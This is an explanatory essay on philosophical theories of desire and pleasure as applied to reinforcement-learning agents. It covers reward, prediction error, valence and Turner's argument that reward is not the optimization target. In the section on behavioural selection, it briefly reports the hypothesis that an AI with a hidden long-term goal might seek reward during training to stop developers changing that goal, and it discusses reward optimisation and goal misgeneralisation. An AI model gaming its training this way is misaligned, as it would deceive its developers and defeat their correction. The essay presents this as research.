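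On Millikan's and Papineau's theory, the actor's tendencies might be desires if training can give them a function. Tan draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that learning from feedback can stabilise behaviour much as natural selection does. If that is enough to give a tendency a function, the tendency to brew has the function of producing tea. But a waiter's habit of filling the pot without thinking has that function too. The theory needs another way to distinguish desires from useful habits before it can clearly settle whether the robot has desires.

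For a good-based theory, the best candidate is the critic, since it evaluates things. With more training, its estimates approach 10 for a hot kettle and 8 for a cold one. But its estimate once the tea is made is 0, because the problem ends there and no further reward will come. If these numbers are appearances of goodness, a hot kettle appears best, not a pot of tea. A critic that rated actions instead of situations would give its highest number to making tea, which suits the theory better. Either way, the program corrects the numbers when they are wrong, so they resemble beliefs about value at least as much as they resemble Oddie's appearances.

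On Schroeder's theory, the relevant part of the program is the one that responds to a representation of finished tea by issuing a reward of 10. Tan applies the theory to an actor-critic program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, and concludes that such programs can plausibly have desires. Tan again relies on Shea to show that the program has representations. The program reliably produces an outcome in varying conditions, it does so because of feedback, and its internal states carry information about the pole that it uses to choose how to move the cart.

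Whether a learner wants something in Schroeder's sense depends largely on whether the code that computes the reward is part of the learner. In Tan's description, the critic itself computes the reward from information about the pole. In many set-ups, separate code for the environment computes it and passes only a number to the learner. The learner in the kitchen would then receive a 10 without using any representation of tea to produce it, and it would be hard to say that it wanted tea.

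If the reward calculation does belong to the robot, the first column of the table shows how Schroeder and Pober differ. The reward for tea is 10 before the robot has made any, so Schroeder would have to say that the robot wants tea from the start. Pober identifies a desire with the tendency to respond to cues that predict a reward, which in the robot means the critic's estimate for a hot kettle. That estimate is 0 until the robot has made its first pot, so on Pober's view the robot does not want tea before then. A forum post, *Human preferences as RL critic values*, gives a human example that favours Pober. Heroin would greatly excite the post's writer's reward system, but the writer does not prefer heroin, because nothing the writer now does or plans is aimed at getting it.

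On Lewis's theory, no part of the robot does enough to count as a desire. The actor produces behaviour, the critic evaluates, and the reward calculation drives learning, but none of them does all three, and nothing in the program corresponds to attention or pleasure. The prediction error is a common cause of everything the robot learns, since it changes both the actor and the critic. But the error falls to zero as the robot masters its task, and the robot goes on making tea. A common cause of learning therefore doesn't have to be a desire, which is a reason to be cautious about making the same inference about the brain.

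### Simulated storms

John Searle's objection applies even to a program that does everything on Lewis's list. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle says nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asks why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The same seems to hold for desire. If a program reproduced every step from Nora's noticing the tin to her drinking the tea, on Searle's view it would only model someone who wants tea, and the computer running it wouldn't want anything. He thinks mental states depend on the particular causal powers of the brain, as lactation depends on the chemistry of the body.

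Functionalists reply that the comparison holds only for some kinds of thing. Rain consists of water, and the forecaster's program contains none. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and two people who play chess on a screen have played chess. A process counts as addition or chess because of how its steps are organised, and a good enough simulation has the same organisation. If desire also depends only on organisation, a complete simulation of a desire is a desire.

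This reply shows that Searle's example depends on the assumption that desire is like rain, so the example can't settle the question alone, but the reply doesn't prove that desire is like chess. The functionalist has the stronger argument about learning. The kitchen program's stored numbers change because of what has happened to it, and it acts differently afterwards, so it does more than describe a learner. Anyone who accepts Schroeder's definition and grants that the program represents tea can't object that its learning is only a simulation.

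The natural-kind defence, however, gives some support to Searle. Putnam's imaginary liquid does everything water does in ordinary life but isn't water. If desire has a hidden essence as water does, a program's states might do everything desires do without being desires. Tan avoids this by taking the essence to be the learning signal, not the dopamine that carries it, and Pober also defines the reward system by what it computes. But in people the chemical and the computation occur together, so the evidence that led Schroeder to the dopamine system can't show which is essential. Choosing the computation already assumes that desire is more like chess, which can be played with pieces of any material, than like water.

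An action-based theorist might care more about where the program is running. When it controls a robot, it makes tea that Nora can drink, but in a simulated kitchen it only changes numbers in the computer's memory. Searle considered robots in the same paper and objected that a camera only gives the program more symbols to process. A functionalist can answer that most of the cells in Nora's brain have never touched tea either, and receive only signals from other cells.

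## Accounts that define desire by how it feels

On a phenomenal account, wanting something consists in a conscious feeling, usually of pleasure or displeasure, or in a readiness to have one. The actions that desires lead to are only their usual effects. So if the computer in Nora's kitchen feels nothing, then on this account it doesn't want tea, even if it really learns.

### Creatures that can only watch

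In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and sensations, but they can't do anything with their bodies and aren't even disposed to act. Strawson thinks they can still want sunshine, since sunshine can please them and rain can make them unhappy. If he's right, desire isn't a disposition to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also argues that no mental state can be about anything without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire.

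One could reply that the Weather Watchers do have a disposition to act, since they would bring out the sun if they could. Milligan answers in *Whimsical Desires* that if we allow conditions as broad as "if they were able to", everyone who has a desire will trivially have a disposition to act on it. By that standard, sand would count as soluble, because it would dissolve if its chemistry were different.

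Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts that the Weather Watchers refute the action theory, but asks why a similar case wouldn't refute accounts based on feeling. In his version, the creatures also lose their capacity for pleasure and displeasure, but they still set standards for the weather and note when it meets them. Roughley thinks the creatures still have the core of wanting, because he takes wanting to be the attitude that someone expresses by saying "Let it be the case that the sun shines". He regards acting and feeling pleased as typical symptoms of this attitude. For example, office cleaners who say they want to empty the bin needn't be looking forward to it.

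The cleaners show that a desire doesn't have to involve pleasure in its object, but their desire may derive from others, such as the desire to keep their jobs. Roughley's creatures have no such underlying desires. A clerk at a weather station also compares each day with a standard, such as whether the temperature reached 20 degrees, without wanting it to. Roughley has to say what distinguishes the creatures from the clerk, and the difference can't be anything the creatures do or feel.

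### Desire as an episode of pleasure

Carolyn Morillo used neuroscience to argue for a pleasure-based theory of desire in "The Reward Event and Motivation" (1990). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she reasoned that a desire explains an action in a non-trivial way, so it must be distinct from the action. She therefore looked for the brain events that start actions. On the evidence of the time, she identified these events with the reward system's release of dopamine, and she identified that release with episodes of pleasure. Since these episodes combine with belief to cause action, as desires do, she concluded that they are desires.

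The evidence for Morillo's argument was that the reward system is active when people and animals feel pleasure, and that drugs or electrodes that stimulate it cause pleasure. Both findings fit the view that dopamine is one cause of pleasure just as well. Later evidence favours that view. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and Berridge and Robinson's rats still liked sugar after losing most of their dopamine. If the event that starts an action isn't the event that feels good, the argument doesn't show that desires are pleasures.

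This theory would have trouble even if the neuroscience were right. Nora still wants to try new teas while she is in dreamless sleep, although she feels no pleasure about tea then. To explain this, a pleasure-based theory needs to include dispositions to feel pleasure as well as episodes of it.

### Pleasure in what one imagines

One such theory, for which Strawson has some sympathy, is that Nora wants tea if she is disposed to feel pleased when she believes she is getting it, or displeased when she believes she isn't. Smithies tests this in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* with examples of people watching an obscure sport in a bar. A depressed woman may want the match to stay on the television and feel nothing when the barman leaves it on. The theory can explain her desire, because she may still have the disposition while her depression blocks it, just as a glass packed to stop it breaking is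 still fragile. Charlotte is a harder case. She wants to see the sport again, but only while she is unsure whether she will get the chance. If she came to believe that she would, or that she wouldn't, she would lose interest and feel neither pleased nor displeased. She therefore wants to see it now without having the disposition the theory requires.

Smithies therefore replaces belief with imagination. On his theory, Nora wants tea if she feels, or would feel, pleased when she imagines having some or displeased when she imagines going without. The stronger the feeling, the stronger the desire. She has to take pleasure in what she imagines. If a quirk of her nerves gave her a pleasant tingle in the toes whenever she imagined rain, it wouldn't follow that she wanted rain.

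Defining desire by how it feels explains how people know what they want. Nora can find out whether she wants another glass of wine by imagining it and noticing how she feels, but she has to ask her brother or watch him to find out whether he wants one. If wanting were a disposition to act, her feelings would only be evidence of it, and she would have to infer her own desires much as she infers his.

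The theory also implies that Radioman doesn't want a radio to be on, because he takes no pleasure in the thought of it. Smithies holds that every intrinsic desire gives a person some reason to act, which many philosophers deny, and he uses pleasure to explain how. On his view, feeling pleasure in something is already a way of evaluating it positively, and a small child can do that without any concept of goodness.

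Smithies adapts another case from David Lewis. A man holds his hand over a flame and feels the same pain as anyone else, but the pain moves him to keep his hand there. The action theory implies that he wants the pain to continue. It seems more natural to say that he wants it to stop but his wiring prevents him from acting on that desire. This interpretation is less obvious if he also plans ahead, for example by buying more candles.

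Pleasure in imagining something may not be enough for desire. A man might enjoy fantasizing about leaving his family to live alone in the woods, yet deny wanting to do it. Smithies replies that the man does want to, but so weakly that it would be misleading to say so. Roughley points out that people also enjoy imagining things that would horrify them if they happened. Smithies can say that someone who likes horror films enjoys the act of imagining but takes no pleasure in the murders.

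Desires without pleasant imaginings also need explaining. In one example, Bob's car has broken down, and he has to walk a long way in the heat to buy beer. According to Smithies, either Bob is pleased at the thought of the walk as a means to beer, or he doesn't want to walk and does it only because he wants the beer. The second description fits the way people say "I don't want to, but I have to." Roughley's example is harder to answer in this way. A woman wants to go to a concert because a friend has told her that she will enjoy it, but she knows too little about it to imagine anything. Smithies could reply that she enjoys the bare thought of a good evening out, but then "imagining" would cover almost any thought.

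The theory also has difficulty with things a person has never considered. Suppose Nora has never heard of smoked tea but would enjoy the idea as soon as someone described it. She has the disposition Smithies describes, so the theory implies that she already wants smoked tea. It seems more accurate to say that she would come to want it, as Marge came to want frogs' legs at dinner.

### Desires that nobody is feeling

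A theory that includes dispositions can account for Nora's desire for tea while she sleeps. Her standing desire is harder to explain when it affects her without her noticing. It made her look at the tin on her boyfriend's counter before she had imagined drinking anything, and a disposition to enjoy imagining tea doesn't explain that. Smithies could say that whatever underlies this disposition in her brain also directs her attention. But then the same state produces the pleasure, the glance and the trip to the kettle, and it is no longer clear why the pleasure alone should define the desire.

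Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, also explains desire in terms of pleasure, but denies that pleasure has to be conscious. For example, the gut sends signals about sugar and fat to structures deep in the brain, and he counts these signals as unconscious pleasures. In his view, a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with some degree of pleasure built into it. This account allows for unconscious desires, but it no longer makes feeling essential to desire.

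On Smithies's theory, animals can have desires if they can picture things and take pleasure in what they picture. They don't need abstract thoughts or any awareness that they are imagining. Simpler creatures that can't imagine alternatives to their present state may have likes and dislikes, but no desires. Smithies compares rats that pursue food they seem to dislike, because of extra dopamine, to Radioman. They have the motivation but probably not the desire. The sodium-starved rats that ran to the salt lever are better candidates for desire, since most of them also seemed to like it, as one would expect if they were imagining salt with pleasure. But researchers can't tell from counting tongue movements whether the rats felt anything.

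Some philosophers object that pleasure-based theories mistake an effect of desire for desire itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that pleasure is normally caused by a gain in the satisfaction of one's desires, and a cause must be distinct from its effect. This is a serious objection to Morillo, who identifies desires with episodes of pleasure. It has less force against Smithies, who treats desire as a disposition. A glass's fragility helps to explain why it broke, even though being fragile is just being disposed to break, and Nora's desire could explain her pleasure in the same way.

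Chris Heathwood makes the stronger claim that being pleased about something is the same as wanting it to be so while believing that it is. Smithies's depressed woman is a counterexample, since she wants the match to stay on and believes it is staying on, but feels no pleasure. Carruthers adds that people often enjoy having finished a tedious job and don't want the job to continue. Heathwood could reply that they want the job to be over, and it is. Carruthers doubts this makes sense, because it is unclear what it could be to desire something you know you already have.

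Kinakin, in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, argues that explaining pleasure by desire also conflicts with representationalism, a popular theory of consciousness that holds that how an experience feels is entirely a matter of what it represents. If ice cream is pleasant because the eater wants the experience of tasting it, she has to be directly aware of that experience. But according to representationalism, when she tries to attend to her experience, she finds only the sweetness of the ice cream.

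### Whether a desire can be conscious at all

In 2004, Hulse, Read and Schroeder (the same Schroeder who defines desire by learning) argued that there are no conscious desires. According to the summary in Theopolis Institute's *Beliefs & Desires* (2004), they conclude this because desires have a different direction of fit from perceptions. Their conclusion would rule out any theory that makes conscious desire the basic kind.

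They ask what the desire could be when someone sits in front of a piece of chocolate and wants it. They rule out the sight of the chocolate. They also rule out an inner command such as "Get that chocolate", because the same words might occur to someone who is only trying to think of examples of commands. Finally, they rule out a feeling that the desire causes, because a feeling caused by a desire is no more a conscious desire than a feeling caused by a brick is a conscious brick.

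The brick comparison works if feelings are only effects of desires. But Smithies holds that the pleasure felt in imagining chocolate *is* the desire in its occurrent form, and the comparison assumes without argument that this is false. The argument also seems to require that everything in consciousness resembles perception. Daniel Friedrich, whose view Lauria and Deonna describe, denies this. He thinks wanting coffee differs from perceiving or believing something about it, much as ordering someone to shut the door differs from asserting that the door is shut, although both are about the same state of affairs. On his view, wanting coffee involves a distinctive feeling of needing it, which perceiving and believing lack.

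Carruthers rejects the claim about desires instead. He thinks desires represent how good or bad something is for the creature, and can do so correctly or incorrectly, as beliefs can. On his view, only intentions and the automatic urges that come with desires require the world to change. This explains how desires could be conscious, but he may be rejecting more than he needs to. Nothing is wrong with Nora's desire for tea if her tin is empty, but the desire may still misrepresent the tea as good if it is poisonous. The first mismatch is about whether she has tea and the second is about whether tea is good for her, so a single desire could be open to both.

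### Where pleasure ends and displeasure begins

Smithies points out that if desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, a functional account of desire requires a functional account of pleasure. A formula for pleasure should presumably distinguish it from displeasure. People feel a real boundary between the two. A toothache that eases from severe to mild has improved but still hurts, while a dull biscuit is worse than a good one and doesn't hurt. Rewards can be positive or negative, but the zero-point argument shows why we can't use a reward's sign to tell whether it is a pleasure or a pain.

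Suppose a task never ends, and an engineer adds the same constant c to every reward. The discounted return of every policy changes by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

Since this amount is the same for all policies, the best policy is still the best. Once the agent's estimates have adjusted, every value V has become V + c/(1 − γ), and the new prediction error is

δ′ = (r + c) + γ[V(next) + c/(1 − γ)] − [V(present) + c/(1 − γ)]

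= r + γV(next) − V(present) + c − (1 − γ)c/(1 − γ)

= δ.

For example, suppose that Nora's kitchen returns to a cold kettle whenever she finishes her tea, so that the problem never ends. Let γ be 0.5 and the reward for tea 8. An engineer then subtracts 20 from every reward, which lowers every value by 40:

| | Original | After subtracting 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for boiling the kettle | −1 | −21 |
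| Reward for making and drinking tea | 8 | −12 |
| Reward for sitting | 0 | −20 |
| Value of a cold kettle | 4 | −36 |
| Value of a hot kettle | 10 | −30 |
| Error if a pot is better than usual by 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the sign of a reward showed whether it felt good or bad, Nora would suffer at every moment in the second column. Yet she makes tea just as she did before, and once she has updated her estimates, a good pot surprises her just as much. The columns' errors differ only while she is learning. Her first error after the change is 20 lower than it would have been, and the gap then closes. Likewise, because utilities can be rescaled, her choices among three drinks couldn't show whether she enjoyed or dreaded them.

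The argument doesn't apply to tasks that end. In the original kitchen, where γ was 0.9 and drinking tea ended the problem, adding 2 to every reward would make sitting forever worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Boiling and brewing would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so she should never make tea. Adding a constant can therefore change whether an agent would rather go on or stop, but that preference doesn't reliably mark the boundary, because people in pain often want to go on living, and someone can enjoy a party and still be ready for it to end.

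A better candidate for the boundary is something that keeps its sign when the constant added to the rewards changes. The prediction error does this once the values have adjusted, and so does a switch between two kinds of behaviour. The forum post *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* proposes that a brain signal keeps the current thought going when positive and discards it when negative. Adding a constant to the rewards needn't turn keeping into discarding. However, the proposal needs to explain why people can worry for hours about something they find very unpleasant.

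### Happiness as a prediction error

The effect of adding a constant is one reason why Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness as its prediction error and not as its reward. They set aside whether an agent consciously experiences this happiness. They divide the error into two parts:

happiness = (reward − expected reward) + γ(new estimate of the future − expected estimate).

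For example, Mary is at ease on a budget flight when an attendant gives her a free drink. As she starts to drink it, she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but she now expects a much worse future, so overall she is unhappy.

The definition implies that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an average happiness of zero, because good and bad luck cancel out. Daswani and Leike connect this with evidence that people tend to return to their usual level of happiness after events such as marriage or paralysis. They admit that the definition doesn't explain why some people's usual level is higher than others'.

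Daswani and Leike also compared their definition with data that Rutledge and colleagues had collected from 18,420 people in a smartphone game. Each player made thirty choices between a sure reward and a gamble, and rated their happiness after every two or three choices. Daswani and Leike's model had an average correlation of 0.56 with these ratings, against 0.60 for Rutledge and colleagues' own model and 0.59 for one that added up rewards. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive. The expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the prediction error was almost the same as the reward.

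Even a better correlation wouldn't have solved the zero-point problem for pleasure. Daswani and Leike's definition provides a boundary between happiness and unhappiness, but they identify pleasure with reward, so the boundary between pleasure and displeasure is still wherever the engineer put it.

Berg, in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, identifies felt valence with prediction error relative to a goal. Berg argues that learning requires a signal with a direction, better or worse, and that this direction can't be separated from how the signal feels. A learner does need to know whether to raise or lower an estimate, but it isn't obvious why a minus sign in a simple program should feel like anything. The account also doesn't fit expected experiences. Juice presumably still tastes good to a monkey that knew it was coming, and a toothache still hurts on its third day, when it is no longer a surprise.

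Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, states more explicitly the assumptions needed to treat a prediction error as a feeling. The error must play the same role in the program as dopamine plays in the brain, and the program must be capable of feeling. What a system feels must depend on its mental states, and similar mental states must produce similar feelings. If these assumptions hold, a program with a positive error may feel something like what people feel when their dopamine rises. Thomas makes these assumptions to explore the question, and doesn't claim that current programs have feelings.

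It would still be unclear which feeling the program had. Given what happened to the rats that lost their dopamine, a feeling associated with dopamine may be closer to an urge than to pleasure. And if the error resembles dopamine only in its role in learning, the comparison leaves out the other things dopamine does.

### What people's feelings follow

Several recent experiments test whether how good or bad something feels depends on its value or on the learning it causes. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, found that people's feelings during learning tasks depended on the reward, the prediction error and comparisons with what might have happened instead, with no single quantity explaining them best. People also preferred options that made them feel better, beyond what the rewards could explain, so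 feelings seem to influence learning as well as result from it.

Classical conditioning studies, in which people learn which cues predict which outcomes, can test whether feelings follow value or changes in value. Across several such studies, *Affective valence tracks value rather than value updates during classical conditioning* reports that feelings followed value. More optimistic expectations also led people to feel better after the outcome. If feelings followed the prediction errors that drive changes in value, optimism would make people feel worse. Someone who expects 4 and gets 10 has an error of 6, and should be happier than someone who expects 8 and gets 10, who has an error of 2.

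Parr (2026), in *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, concludes that the valence of a response depends on how desirable something is relative to a comparison point. That point could be the missing boundary, because an outcome above it would feel good and one below it would feel bad. If the point moves with the rewards, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the valence. Suppose the reward for tea is 8 and the comparison point is 5, so tea is 3 above the point. After the engineer subtracts 20 from both, the reward is −12 and the point is −15, so tea is still 3 above it.

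The theory then has to explain what sets the comparison point. If it were whatever a person had got used to, a lasting toothache should stop hurting. A bodily set point, such as the right amount of fluid, wouldn't drift with habit, but it is hard to see an equivalent for winning money in an experiment.

### Valence as a representation of value

Pleasure and displeasure may not lie on one scale with a zero between them, even though people can weigh one against the other. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, reports that largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence. Suppose someone with a sensitive tooth eats ice cream and gets 3 units of pleasure from the taste and 3 of pain from the cold. A single reward of 3 − 3 = 0 would be the same as the reward for eating nothing, though the two experiences feel quite different. On this view, positive and negative valence are different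 kinds of state, and an engineer who adds them together loses that distinction.

Carruthers argues that valence represents adaptive value, roughly how good or bad something is for an organism's survival and reproduction. The main rival theory, imperativism, treats valence as a command to have more or less of the experience it belongs to. Carruthers replies that valence reliably carries information about what is good or bad for an organism, and that this information explains why valence is useful for learning and making decisions. He concludes that valence must represent value even if it also includes a command. He adds that if valence is the basis of all decisions, imperativism implies that people only ever act to get experiences for themselves, so a father looking after his sick child would be trying to change his own feelings.

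His account fits the finding about optimism fairly well. Beliefs can change valence directly, as when a wine tastes better to people who expect it to be good. The account also fits his claim that valence can be unconscious, since he thinks valence helps determine which stimuli get enough attention to become conscious. But if an unconscious state can represent value and guide decisions, something else must explain why some of these states feel good or bad.

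### Which states of a program could be feelings

Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk from 2026, separates the question of consciousness from the question of what else a state must do to be a valenced experience. He leaves open whether such experiences are evaluations or commands. On his proposal, a valenced experience is a state that meets these conditions:

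- It picks out something present or imagined, such as an action, a stimulus or a state of affairs.
- It motivates behaviour that implies an evaluation of that thing, perhaps by causing the system to learn.
- It doesn't cause the behaviour directly, but feeds into further processing. (Butlin offers this condition tentatively.)
- It is conscious.

A person stops touching a bruise if touching it feels bad, and tries to see a view again if it is beautiful. In doing so, she treats the touch as bad and the view as good. But an animal that has learned to turn left at a junction doesn't treat the junction as good or bad by turning, because the junction just triggers the turn.

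Butlin applies these conditions to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its value network estimates how good a board position is for the program. Before making a move, AlphaGo looks ahead to possible positions, and the estimates make it more likely to choose moves that lead to the better ones. Butlin treats these estimates as candidates for valenced experience, although the program receives no rewards and learns nothing while it plays. The estimates concern positions the program has, in a sense, imagined, and they influence its choice through further processing. This is also close to Smithies's description of desire, except that nothing shows that AlphaGo takes pleasure in the positions it considers.

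Butlin reaches a different verdict on deep Q-networks, which take in a situation, such as the screen of a video game, and output an estimated value for each available action. The program typically takes the action with the highest value. He thinks these values are more like feelings of motivation than like pleasure or pain, because they are the result of the whole evaluation, not an input to further thought. Someone who feels moved to stand up isn't yet having a pleasant or unpleasant experience of standing up.

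The distinction relies on the tentative third condition. If an engineer added a planner that used the same action values to compare longer sequences of moves, those values would become inputs to further processing even though the network that produced them had not changed. Butlin says the theory needs a fuller account of how a valenced experience must affect behaviour.

The zero-point argument also applies to AlphaGo. An engineer could have it rate positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, or from 0 to 1, and with matching changes elsewhere the program would choose the same moves. On the second scale, no position has a negative value. AlphaGo's choices therefore show that it ranks some positions above others, but not that it treats the lower-ranked ones as bad. Butlin's examples of stopping, avoiding and withdrawing would be clearer evidence of treating something as bad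 than a ranking is.

Some philosophers would exclude all such programs because they think nothing is good or bad for a system that doesn't have to keep itself alive. Butlin replies that animals also have valenced experiences connected with reproduction, which doesn't keep the individual alive. He adds that a non-living system could copy the internal processes behind these experiences. If conscious experience depends only on what goes on inside a system, the copy should feel what the animal feels. Searle would object that simulating these processes doesn't produce the feelings, just as he argues that simulating understanding doesn't produce understanding.

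## What training by reward or loss leaves in an artificial agent

AlphaGo's estimates of board positions, which Butlin treats as candidates for valenced experience, came from training. Its designers chose the training procedure and signal but didn't write the estimates. To work out what a trained system might want, we first need to know what a reward or loss does to it.

### A single training step

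Suppose the robot in Nora's kitchen has one button for tea and one for coffee, and its policy has a single adjustable parameter, θ. It presses the tea button with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

and otherwise presses the coffee button. Training starts at θ = 0, where p is 0.5. The robot happens to press the tea button, and the reward function returns 10. A policy-gradient method then changes θ by

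α × reward × slope,

where α is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and the slope is how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with θ. The slope is 1 − p for tea and −p for coffee. With α = 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. Other first steps would have had other effects:

| Button pressed | Reward | Change in θ | New chance of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
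| Tea | 10 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Tea | 2 | +0.1 | 52% |
| Tea | −10 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Coffee | 6 | −0.3 | 43% |

The reward only scales the change in θ. The policy never takes it as an input, and nobody could recover it from the new θ, because a reward of 2 with a learning rate of 0.5 would also have raised θ by 0.5. If Nora disconnected the reward calculation after training, the robot would make tea as before.

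In the last row, coffee becomes more likely after earning 6, although tea would have earned 10, because this simple method doesn't compare the two. Tea becomes more likely over many tries only because it moves θ further than coffee does. At θ = 0 the robot presses each button half the time, so the average change in θ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.1, in favour of tea.

A loss works similarly in next-word prediction, which is how language models, the networks behind chatbots, begin their training. Suppose a network is given "Nora put the kettle" and assigns "on" a probability of 0.5, "away" 0.3 and "down" 0.2. The next word in the text is "on", so the usual loss, −ln p for the correct word, is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. In a simplified version, the training procedure adjusts the score behind each probability, adding 1 − p for the correct word and subtracting p for each of the others. The scores change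 by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, the probability of "on" rises to 0.68, and the loss falls to 0.38.

This is the policy-gradient rule with a reward of 1, except that the text supplies the action. The update depends only on the slope of the loss, not on its value of 0.69, so adding 100 to every loss wouldn't change it. The update makes the network more likely to continue with "on". The network may also contain something like an aim of predicting well, but we can't tell from the update rule whether it does.

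### The case against reward as the target

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained with reward generally won't learn to pursue it. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can't have both. By this definition, an agent can be a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward.

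In one of Turner's examples, someone eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "The pizza shop is nearby." Thoughts about reward get stronger only if the person was having them. Now suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has no history of acting to get the button pressed. If it cares about tidy rooms and can plan, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about pressing it.

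One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people don't generally pursue it. Selection alone therefore doesn't make reward the target, but reward could still be the target, since a system that pursued it would also have done well in training.

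Turner allows for exceptions. Value iteration, for example, calculates the value of every state by repeatedly passing values back from later states to earlier ones. If a drug on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, its value would eventually reach the agent's present state, and the agent would set off to get it. But real agents can't explore every possibility, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner also thinks that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without eating it than eat pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't equate pleasure with reward, but if they were the same, most people would choose as reward optimisers do in this case.

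### Planning, learning to learn, and selection

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent has no built-in model for predicting what its actions will do. Critics point out that other systems do search for reward. AlphaGo, for instance, looks ahead for moves that lead to a win, which counts as a reward of 1. Some developers have a language model write several answers and use the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to predict people's judgments.

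These examples fit Turner's definition to different degrees. AlphaGo searches only among legal moves, so it never has a choice between winning and writing a 1 into its own memory. A procedure that picks the highest-scoring answer will pick a useless answer that scores 9 over a helpful one that scores 8. That procedure is a reward optimiser by design, though the language model that wrote the answers isn't necessarily one.

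A policy can also learn a learning procedure of its own. Suppose one lever pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the two occasionally swap. A simple policy trained to press the left lever will keep pressing it after a swap until further training changes its parameters. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can do better if its inputs include past rewards. It can learn to behave as if it were weighing the evidence, and so switch levers without any change to its parameters. If the odds that it has the good lever start at 99 to 1, each press without a payout divides them by 4, because the bad lever fails four times as often. After three failures the odds are about 1.5 to 1 in favour of staying, and after four they are about 2.6 to 1 in favour of switching.

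A policy-gradient method uses reward only to scale changes to the network, but it can still produce a policy that tracks reward. The form of the update therefore doesn't rule out such a policy. But getting payouts is the whole task in this example, so the example can't show whether the network would choose reward over completing a task.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) observe that several kinds of motive can produce behaviour that training favours. A system might pursue reward for its own sake, follow a collection of habits suited to different contexts, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. In the last case, it could seek reward during training to keep developers from changing that goal.

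Training on varied tasks seems to make an agent more likely to pursue reward as a goal, because a habit of working out how somebody will grade the result can help in hundreds of kinds of task, while a habit of picking up rubbish helps in only one. Turner raised this possibility in 2022, but added that such training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks. He has since dropped his separate argument that a system would form other goals before it knew anything about reward. Language models are trained on text about rewards and grades before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about them from the start.

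### Where a planner's target can sit

It is easier to see where a target could be stored in an agent with separate parts for predicting and evaluating. Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that has a model of the world and learned estimates of how rewarding different things are. It chooses plans by these estimates and can't check an untried plan against the true reward function. Byrnes compares the agent to someone who acts on her desires while a small demon, representing the learning rule, edits them. If she gives a situation 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever she was thinking about. The whole system can be said to maximise reward, but the part that plans pursues whatever its desires are about.

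Those desires attach to concepts in the agent's model of the world, and the reward signal can be one of these concepts. Suppose Nora's robot predicts reward by adding a value for "tea in the cup" and a value for "the reward counter goes up". The learning rule divides each correction equally among the active concepts. If the robot learns about tea first, the value of tea rises to 10. When it later discovers the counter, its predictions are already right, so the error is 0 and the counter gets no value. If both concepts are active from the start, each ends up with a value of 5.

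An engineer then offers each robot a choice between tea with the counter switched off and a rising counter without tea. The robot that learned about tea first values tea at 10 and the counter at 0, so it chooses the tea. The robot that learned about both together values each at 5 and is indifferent. Both robots received the same rewards for the same actions and differ only in when they noticed the tea and the counter. Byrnes calls this rule "Finders Keepers" and compares it to blocking, in which rats did not learn about a sound when a light already predicted food. The rule is one reason Byrnes expects such agents to want reward weakly, along with other things. Language models may be an exception, since they already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

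In Byrnes's agent, engineers know which part holds the evaluations, even if they can't interpret them. An ordinary policy network may contain no planner, and researchers have to infer the network's target, if it has one, from what it does in new situations.

### Agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

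Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but appears to pursue something other than what earned it reward. To distinguish this from simple failure, they compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old location and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck elsewhere.

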